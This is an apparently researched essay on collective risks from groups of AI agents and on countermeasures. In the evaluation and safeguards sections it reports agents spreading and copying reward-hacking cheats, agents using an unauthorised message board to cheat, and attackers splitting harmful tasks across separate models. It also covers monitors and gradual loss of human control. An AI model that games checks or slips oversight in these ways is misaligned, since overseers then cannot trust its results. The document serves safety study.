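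Most tests leave out other agents, but they don't have to. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests that examined leading models in groups. By August 2026, Anderson could name two exceptions in developers' published reports on their models: a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena and some basic group tests of Anthropic's Opus 5. A tester can also show one agent messages from invented colleagues. Anderson accepts that this might bring out the same misconduct, but says it cannot show how a large group would develop.

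Nobody could test every combination of agents in a large group. A thousand different agents form 499,500 pairs, which would take almost a year to test at a minute per pair. If the thousand are copies of one model, a single pair can stand in for the rest. But testing one pair still reveals little about larger groups, because a majority's influence on each agent can change with the size of the group.

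### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the four agents that chose the wrong job candidate although together they had all the facts. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the three copies that sabotaged one another's translations. In *collusion*, agents, such as sellers, cooperate when people want them to compete. They also list seven risk factors for these failures. Most of these factors have already appeared in other settings.

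| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Facts divided among four agents |
| Network effects | A small change in members or links alters the whole group | A shared library that spreads a cheat |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad habits | Pricing programs that learn to punish price cuts |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | The two booksellers' programs |
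| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make harmful ones | Two systems that each doubt the other will wait |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | An attack that combines many agents' discoveries |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and be attacked | Harmful instructions that pass from agent to agent |

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) object that a taxonomy cannot show which conditions are enough to cause a failure, whether the failure requires a minimum number of agents, or whether a small change in the rules would prevent it. The taxonomy is useful for deciding what to test, but it is not evidence of how often groups fail.

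In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite fewer than 60%. An editor checking any single rewrite might accept the loss, which was about 6% each time. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version can leave out details on purpose.

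They also describe work by Jones and colleagues, who asked models to write code with deliberate security holes. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards, combined with a weaker one whose safeguards had been removed, succeeded 43% of the time. The weaker model was safe by itself only because it lacked skill. Anderson gives a real case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, where hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Both cases show that safe-looking parts can add up to a dangerous whole, but because a person combined the parts each time, they don't show that agents would do so unprompted.

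### Agents that defer alone but not together

In the cable game, the two systems could still reach the better outcome if each expected the other to wait. The main example in the later version by Agrawal and colleagues removes that possibility. Agents A and B each control one advert, and each can launch it, scrap it or let a marketing manager decide. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly. Each agent expects its own advert to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is unsure of both figures. If both adverts run, A's gets 40% of a shared budget and B's gets 60%. The table shows A's expected gain, then B's.

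| | B launches | B waits | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its advert, A prefers to wait (0.49) rather than launch (0.48), because the manager will probably stop a bad advert. B likewise prefers to wait if A scraps its advert. But when both are waiting, A can do slightly better by launching, because the manager then can't run B's advert alone, which A thinks would lose money. Once A launches, B does better by launching too. Both launching is the only pair of choices where neither agent gains by switching alone, yet both agents expect less from it than from both waiting.

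The proof depends on what an agent's action adds to what the other agent is already doing. With the figures used here, an agent waits only if its expected gain from acting is no more than half the variance, a measure of its uncertainty. When B's advert isn't running, A's expected gain is 0.48 and half the variance is 0.50, so A waits. If B's advert is already running, launching A's advert moves 40% of the budget from an advert that A distrusts to one it likes. The expected gain is then 0.38 and half the variance is 0.16, so A launches.

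If each advert had its own budget, the total profit would be the sum of the two. B's profit would add the same amount to each of A's options, so A would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that defer alone also defer together. But a small fixed bonus for running both adverts can stop this result from holding.

The result does not depend on the margin being as small as 0.01. By the same formula, launching both adverts is stable whenever each agent expects its own advert to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to lose the same amount, although both waiting may sometimes be stable too. The result depends more on the assumptions about people and communication. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting could never leave an agent worse off. The agents also cannot talk, and each keeps its low opinion of the other's advert even though it knows the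 other disagrees. If they could compare their evidence, they might both decide to wait.

### Failures with a common cause

Agents can also fail together without reacting to one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. The failures could be independent, or they could all share one cause, such as a flaw in the underlying model that a certain date triggers.

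| On any given day | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least 100 failures | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Testing one agent cannot distinguish the two cases, because its failure rate is the same in both. If the company's staff can take over the work of ten agents, they will almost always cope with independent failures. If the failures share a cause, the staff will be overwhelmed about once every three years. Until that happens, the system with the shared cause will look safer, because it has a 90% chance of going 100 days without a failure, while the other system will have failures on most days.

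Even a small shared risk of failure changes the risk of disaster. If a tenth of each agent's failure risk comes from a shared cause, the 1,000 agents will still average one failure a day, but all of them will fail together about once in 10,000 days.

Buying agents from different developers should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because when the official answer is wrong, two good models will both choose the right answer and be marked as making the same error.

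The 60% also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. Suppose two models are both wrong on five questions, giving the same answer to three of them, and each is also wrong on five more that the other gets right. They agree on 60% of the questions both got wrong, but on only 20% (three of 15) of the questions at least one got wrong. For a company that uses one model to check another, the second figure is closer to the share of errors the check would miss.

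Anderson worries about agents that behave well in most situations but badly in a particular one. Many agents at an AI company may work in the same code repository, so one misleading file could affect them all at once. They would not need a common plan or a lasting wish to do harm, so a safety case that only ruled out lasting bad goals would not cover this danger.

### How far better agents would help

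Much of the trouble in groups may still start with individuals. Anderson notes that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the unauthorised message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. In DeepMind's swarm, the cheat would not have spread if every agent had obeyed the rule against cheating.

Making each agent more reliable would prevent much harm. In a group of 100, cutting each agent's chance of starting a cheat from 1% to 0.01% cuts the chance that at least one does from 63% to 1%. But in a group of 10,000 such agents, the chance would be 63% again, so to keep it low, developers would have to make agents more reliable as fast as customers added more of them.

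If bad groups form from the worst-behaved agents, a good average test score is also less reassuring. Perhaps 6% of OpenAI's agents used the message board. Anderson expects swarms to have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence from July mixed, since that group had only the modest goal of passing its test.

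More honest agents would not help where nobody has cheated, as when agents flood a queue or launch competing adverts. More skilful agents might help, and Anthropic's newest model was much better than older ones at pooling facts. A defender of single-agent testing could say that a truly safe agent would foresee and avoid such problems. That makes "safe" mean safe in any group, so the claim that safe agents make a safe group is true almost by definition, and no test of an agent alone could show that it is safe in this sense.

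### Crowds, markets and copies

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of human crime can explain misconduct that arises between AI agents. Like crowds and markets, groups of agents have feedback loops and cascades, but they differ from them in ways that affect both how dangerous they are and how easily the danger can be controlled.

| | Human crowds | Markets | Groups of AI agents |
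|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Seconds, if programs trade | Minutes to days |
| Sameness | Members differ widely | Firms differ, but may use similar strategies | Often copies of one model |
| Records | Posts and interviews | Exact trades, but little on motives | Messages and written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading |
| Changing the members | Slow and uncertain | Each firm must change its own program | A developer can retrain or withdraw every copy it controls |

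A group of identical agents withstands small disturbances better than a varied crowd does, but a larger disturbance can make every agent misbehave. In Granovetter's crowd, whose thresholds are evenly spaced, each person who joins brings in the next. Suppose instead that 100 identical agents would each join in misconduct once ten others had. None would start on its own, and a fault that made nine misbehave would spread no further. If the fault made ten misbehave, the other 90 would all join at once. Real copies are less uniform because they receive different information. The 100 copies in DeepMind's swarm, for example, divided into four camps.

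Copies of an agent may also have less to fear than human rioters do, because they can't be arrested, though they may expect a grader to fail them. Human crowds are therefore better evidence that cascades can happen among agents than of how large or frequent those cascades will be.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about industrial plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling. Each problem was manageable alone, but nobody had prepared for them to happen together.

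Perrow held that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not plan. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can increase the risk by adding interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had fitted as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

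Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run such systems with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety to constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to stop work when they see a danger. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found so many near-accidents that he largely sided with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because a long safe record can come from good practice or from luck.

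Groups of AI agents are often complex in Perrow's sense, since agents find channels that nobody intended them to use. How tightly coupled they are depends more on their designers. DeepMind's automatic library was tightly coupled, because a false proof could spread before a person had looked at it. The whistleblowers saw the danger, as a good aircraft carrier crew would, but had no power to stop work. The swarm's failure is weak evidence against the Berkeley researchers, because nobody had tried their remedy there.

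### Gradual loss of human control

Perrow's accidents are sudden, but Darius and colleagues also count slow, large-scale erosion as a systemic risk. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines human control eroding this way as companies automate their management one after another. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until nobody understands them well enough to intervene and they use up resources that people need to live. Stopping one company would not help, because another would take its place.

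Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture. They say institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for instance, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and people might find it harder to defend themselves through votes or strikes.

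The early steps are plausible. A haulage firm with a 3% profit margin cannot spend an extra 5% to have people check every route if its competitors don't. Each firm may drop the checks reluctantly, and none of them decides that the industry should run without human supervision.

It is much less clear that this would end in a permanent loss of control. In the discussion of Critch's essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that for that to happen, the companies' AI systems would have to be failing the people they worked for, since systems that served their owners would warn them and protect their interests. If he is right, the danger still lies mainly in the individual systems. Critch answered that owners who acted on such warnings could lose out to competitors. That depends on governments failing to impose the same rules on everybody, and slow changes at least give them time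 to act. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades that programs had already made, so people could still correct the result.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments too may come to rely on AI and have less reason to listen to citizens. This makes the theory hard to test, because any institution that might correct the problem could also fail. The early steps are worth watching for, but no study has shown that they lead to the final one. Hammond and colleagues mention loss of control only in passing.

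### Responsibility among many contributors

People often identify a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. With many contributors, this test can clear all of them. Suppose a server crashes at 500 requests a second, and seven agents each send 100. Removing any one agent would still leave 600, so none counts as a cause. Under a more refined test, an agent is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of contributors that was sufficient for the harm. Any five agents were just enough to crash the server, so each of the seven was necessary to some such set and counts as a cause. This test doesn't determine how much of the damage each agent's owner should pay for.

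Legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that even with a single agent, perhaps neither the developer nor the user is liable if neither could reasonably have expected its behaviour. If courts resolved that problem, the existing rule of joint and several liability could help when a group of agents causes harm. It lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who must then recover the others' shares.

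*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem about collectives of people and AI agents. Above a certain level of joint autonomy, no rule can both assign all of the responsibility and hold contributors responsible only for what they caused and had insight into. If three contributors had 30%, 20% and 10% of the necessary insight, they could bear at most 60% of the responsibility, and nobody would be responsible for the other 40%. The law can avoid this gap by dropping one of the conditions. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for certain harms whether or not it could have foreseen them, which compensates the victim but may seem unfair to the company.

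*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It divides responsibility into the ability to address a risk, the duty to do so, and causal influence, meaning that the harm occurs if the party fails to act. The experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged users and the public most vulnerable. These are opinions about AI risks in general, but the mismatch between who is responsible and who is vulnerable could be worse for collective harms, because each developer can also blame the others.

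The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly easy case because OpenAI had trained the agents, was running all of them and controlled the software store through which they met. If the 700 attackers had instead belonged to 700 customers of several developers and had met on a public website, each customer could have truthfully said that the attack would have happened without their agent.

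## Measures against collective harms and what they achieved

Preventing collective harm means changing something the members have in common, such as how fast their actions reach one another, what a ranking rewards or what the law requires. Deciding who was to blame would not have stopped 700 agents with 700 owners. Markets and social platforms have changed shared conditions like these for years, while most such measures for AI agents are recent proposals.

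### Trading halts

During the Flash Crash of 2010, some dealers stopped trading while others went on selling. US exchanges now pause together. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has kept each share within a price band, which for most large companies is within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95, so an order can no longer go through at one cent. If the lowest asking price stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

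Trading pauses can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening, the exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, according to a research note by the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. With some of the shares paused, dealers could not tell the value of the basket, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

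A halt may also speed up the selling it is meant to stop, because investors who fear being locked in sell before prices reach the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that the prospect of a market-wide halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

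In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day of trading, the market fell 5%, and within a few minutes of reopening it was down 7%. Three days later the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator dropped the rule that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the speed of the second drop on both days fits the model.

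In March 2020 the American market fell 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time, but never reached the second threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had designed and run the system, and four halts with no comparison group can't prove much. Still, the difference from China makes sense, because an American investor who failed to sell before the first threshold risked a 15-minute wait, with the next threshold six points away, while a Chinese investor had only two points left before trading stopped for the day.

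### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so it slows rumours by limiting forwarding, whatever a message says. After rumours about child kidnappers led to lynchings in India in 2018, the company limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and it extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded five or more times in a chain. WhatsApp said the number of such messages then fell by 70%. This is the company's own count, and it includes harmless jokes and true warnings as well as false rumours.

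An invented example shows why the size of a forwarding limit matters. Suppose that of every 100 people who receive a rumour, 32 forward it to two chats each and eight forward it to 20 each, with one new person in every chat. The 100 recipients produce 224 more, a gain of 2.24. A limit of five chats affects only the eight heaviest forwarders and reduces the gain to 1.04. The rumour still grows, but in the fourth round it reaches about 117 new people instead of about 2,500. A limit of one chat reduces the gain to 0.4, and the rumour dies out.

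In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated the effect of forwarding limits, basing the simulation on public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed the spread of content considerably but did not stop highly viral content. The delay is useful if somebody uses the time, for example to publish a correction. Users can also get around the limits by forwarding a message repeatedly or copying its text into a new one, so the limits work mainly against people who share without much thought.

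### Notes that both sides find helpful

A platform can also change what succeeds on it instead of slowing everything. *Bridging* systems reward content that people who usually disagree approve of, whereas engagement ranking rewards posts that one camp loves and the other attacks. The main large-scale example is Community Notes on X, which uses bridging to choose corrections to attach to posts.

Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes. The software models each rating as the sum of an overall baseline, how generous the rater usually is, the note's own score, and a term for how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. It infers viewpoints from past ratings rather than from questions about politics. X publishes a note only if the note's own score is high enough, normally at least 0.40.

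Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right approves of note A, while 70% of each side approves of note B. A simple vote would favour A by 80 to 70, but the model gives B the higher score because it attributes much of A's support to that note's political slant.

Published notes reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. They estimate that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but reposts over a post's whole life by only a little over 11%. If so, about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the system widely, and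 suspect that the notes come too late.

The delay is partly due to requiring agreement, because the software has to wait for enough ratings from both camps. The camps may never agree on the most divisive subjects, and X publishes fewer than one in ten of the notes that volunteers write. In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which may produce drafts sooner, but the notes still have to wait for human ratings. A more serious objection is that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Raters could approve a note that repeats a myth popular in both camps, or reject an accurate one because it embarrasses their side.

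A platform could apply the same principle when ranking posts, so that it takes effect from the first hour. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that reordering a feed can change people's feelings, but the experiment tested demoting hostile posts, not rewarding agreement.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

A law might make a platform adopt a less profitable ranking, which users can't do. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess *systemic risks* every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The risks include harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights and mental health. The companies must consider how their recommendation systems and any manipulation by automated accounts affect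 them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response, such as changing the ranking. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement has had one quick success. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. By August TikTok had withdrawn the scheme and made a legally binding promise not to bring it back. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges, and was not based on Articles 34 and 35. In January 2026 the Commission opened an inquiry that covers X's recommendation system, and in February it preliminarily found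 that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the harm from endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations.

These cases show that regulators can remove a feature, but not whether the annual assessments have reduced any collective harm, because the law took effect for each platform across the whole EU at once and left no comparison group. The companies also assess themselves, and the law never defines "systemic risk" precisely. That vagueness lets the law cover harms nobody foresaw, but critics worry that it also lets officials press platforms to demote lawful speech.

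### Shared pricing software

American law on pricing programs has concentrated on the data competitors share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents high. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to use confidential data to train its models only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

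New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. Courts have not treated shared software as illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same program. The plaintiffs no longer claimed that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data.

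Nobody has yet measured how these rules affect prices. The rules also leave out the cases that best fit the definition of tacit collusion. The programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated shared no data except public prices, and the sellers had no agreement. Two shops that use the same language model to set prices might count as sharing an algorithm in California, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of an agreement or coercion. A broader ban could prevent this harm, but it would also cover shops that use software to cut the price of food about to spoil.

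### Warnings, reviewers and penalties for AI agents

Researchers have begun to test safeguards for groups of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code specially to satisfy the test, and to give up and explain if they could not finish.

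Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. The table shows what several measures achieved, mostly against a cheat that Vaid had planted. All these agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Measure | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
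|---|---|---|
| Line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| Honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| Honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat not labelled as accepted | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the chat, with the cheat not labelled as accepted | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents throughout a network of 256 | 30% | 12% |

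Chat warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had labelled it as accepted. This may help explain why the whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm had so little influence, since the library had already accepted the false proofs when they spoke up. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

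Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Agents can still learn from rejected code how to pass the test. The obvious next step is to hide that code from other agents, but Vaid did not try this. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna.

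The choice of model made more difference than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But the study is a preprint by a single researcher. Its tasks also could not be completed honestly, and seeing a cheat may have a much weaker effect where honest work can succeed.

### Rules that agents enforce themselves

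DeepMind's researchers want to give agents powers that, by Clark's account, the whistleblowers lacked, such as the ability to dispute a claim or punish a cheat. They take their approach from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and pastures. Members help make the rules, monitor one another and apply *graduated sanctions*, which start mild and get harsher with each offence.

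*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents write together, sets out such a ladder: warnings, limits on how often an agent may act, suspension and finally a ban. A fisherman and his neighbours remember his last fine, but the proposal acknowledges that an agent that starts each job with no memory can't learn from a penalty. It therefore relies on sanctions to contain an offender as well as to deter it. Limiting an agent to one file an hour, for example, reduces the damage it can do even if it has learned nothing. Vaid's result for the audit line supports this caution about deterrence, because two-thirds of the agents copied the cheat although the record showed that its author had been penalised.

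In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of agents shared a simulated fishery that would collapse if they caught too much. The agents could write and enforce their own rules, voting to fine members for large catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there was too little for everyone to live on. DeepMind's swarm was closer to the second case, since a conjecture closed by one agent was no longer available to the others.

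Software could enforce the rules instead. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for changing agents' incentives through monitoring, rewards and sanctions. A companion paper on price-setting agents, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), describes a system in which a public file lists the rules and penalties, a controller applies them automatically, and a permanent log links each penalty to its rule.

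Kolt (2026), writing about the law of agency, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. An automatic controller can keep up with the agents' speed, but it is less help with opacity because it can punish only what its rules can recognise. According to The Next Web, DeepMind's checking program, an automatic controller of this kind, blocked four commands that could be used to cheat, and an agent found a fifth. The researchers argue that a better checker would not have solved the problem, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can repair them.

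### Cutting communication or keeping it open

The most direct way to stop a cheat from spreading is to keep agents apart. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. Dividing a swarm into clusters might therefore slow the spread of a cheat, though the experiment was too small to show this with confidence.

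Limiting what an agent carries from one job to the next may take fewer resources. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

A company that fully isolated its agents from one another would give up the gains from having them work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. According to the article, OpenAI said in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days.

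DeepMind's researchers object that isolation would also fail. In passages quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that agents without a legitimate channel will build one that nobody monitors, so developers should provide attractive channels that people can inspect.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's agents were never fully isolated, because they could all write to the same software store. The incident shows that leaky isolation fails, but it provides little evidence about complete separation. No one knows whether an official message board would have kept the agents off the unofficial one. An experiment could test this by leaving the same loophole open to two sets of agents, giving only one set an official board, and counting how many agents in each set used the loophole.

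Openness did not protect DeepMind's swarm either. Honest agents used the open channel to expose the cheat, but nobody was reading their complaints, so the channel was little better than a hidden one. Isolating the agents would probably have limited how many cheated, although the one that found the flaw could have kept using it alone.

A pause, like the one in share trading, might keep some of the benefits of both. If the library had held every new proof for an hour, a person would have had time to look before other agents could copy the cheat from it. Genuine proofs would also have arrived an hour late, and agents could still have described the cheat on the message board. Nobody has tested such a delay in a swarm.

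### Independent monitors, group tests and outside investigators

If people can't read thousands of messages an hour, other AI models will have to read most of them. Researchers who worry about correlated failure want monitors to run on different models from the agents they watch. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their errors are fully independent, together they miss 1%. If the second monitor misses 60% of the violations the first missed, together they miss 6%. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents and still caught nearly every cheat, so a shared model does not always create a blind spot, but the reviewer was looking for one simple offence. No study described here has compared same-model and different-model monitors in a large group of agents.

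The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for tests of how agents behave when they interact, and for standard agent IDs that would help trace an action to whoever is responsible. Vaid's experiments show that group tests are feasible but can easily mislead. Cheating spread through the networks of 256 agents on the first programming problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second, so a tester who used only the second problem would have passed every network.

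Outside investigation can find what tests miss, as the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did. The inquiry's value depends on later changes that nobody has yet measured. The inquiry also needed OpenAI's invitation, whereas air accident investigators can demand evidence from an unwilling airline. A similar power over AI companies would need legislation. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* points out that the EU's AI Act concentrates on evaluating individual models.

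### Governing the environment that agents share

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) give the general argument behind many of these proposals. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that continue bring home the catch. Next time fewer captains will turn back, although their characters have not changed. People have laws, reputations and customs that reduce the disadvantage of restraint, while AI agents have hardly any of these. Bariach and Law therefore want developers to work as seriously on the conditions under which agents interact as on the agents themselves.

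They accept that safer agents make a safer environment. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that good training can help a great deal, since it stayed honest when cheats had been accepted all around it. But it lost nothing by being honest there. In DeepMind's swarm, the agents that refused to cheat ran out of conjectures to prove. It is plausible that a company whose honest agents kept losing contracts might switch to less scrupulous ones, but nobody has yet tested this.

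Their comparison with Thomas Hobbes, who thought people escape constant conflict by submitting to a sovereign, raises the question of who would govern the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, say this depends on where the agents meet. A company that runs all of them can change the rules alone, as OpenAI could with its software store. In a marketplace used by several companies, the members have to agree on rules, and each has an interest in bending them. On the open internet, no authority is in charge. The German wiki had only its administrator, who could not delete pages as fast as the agents created them.
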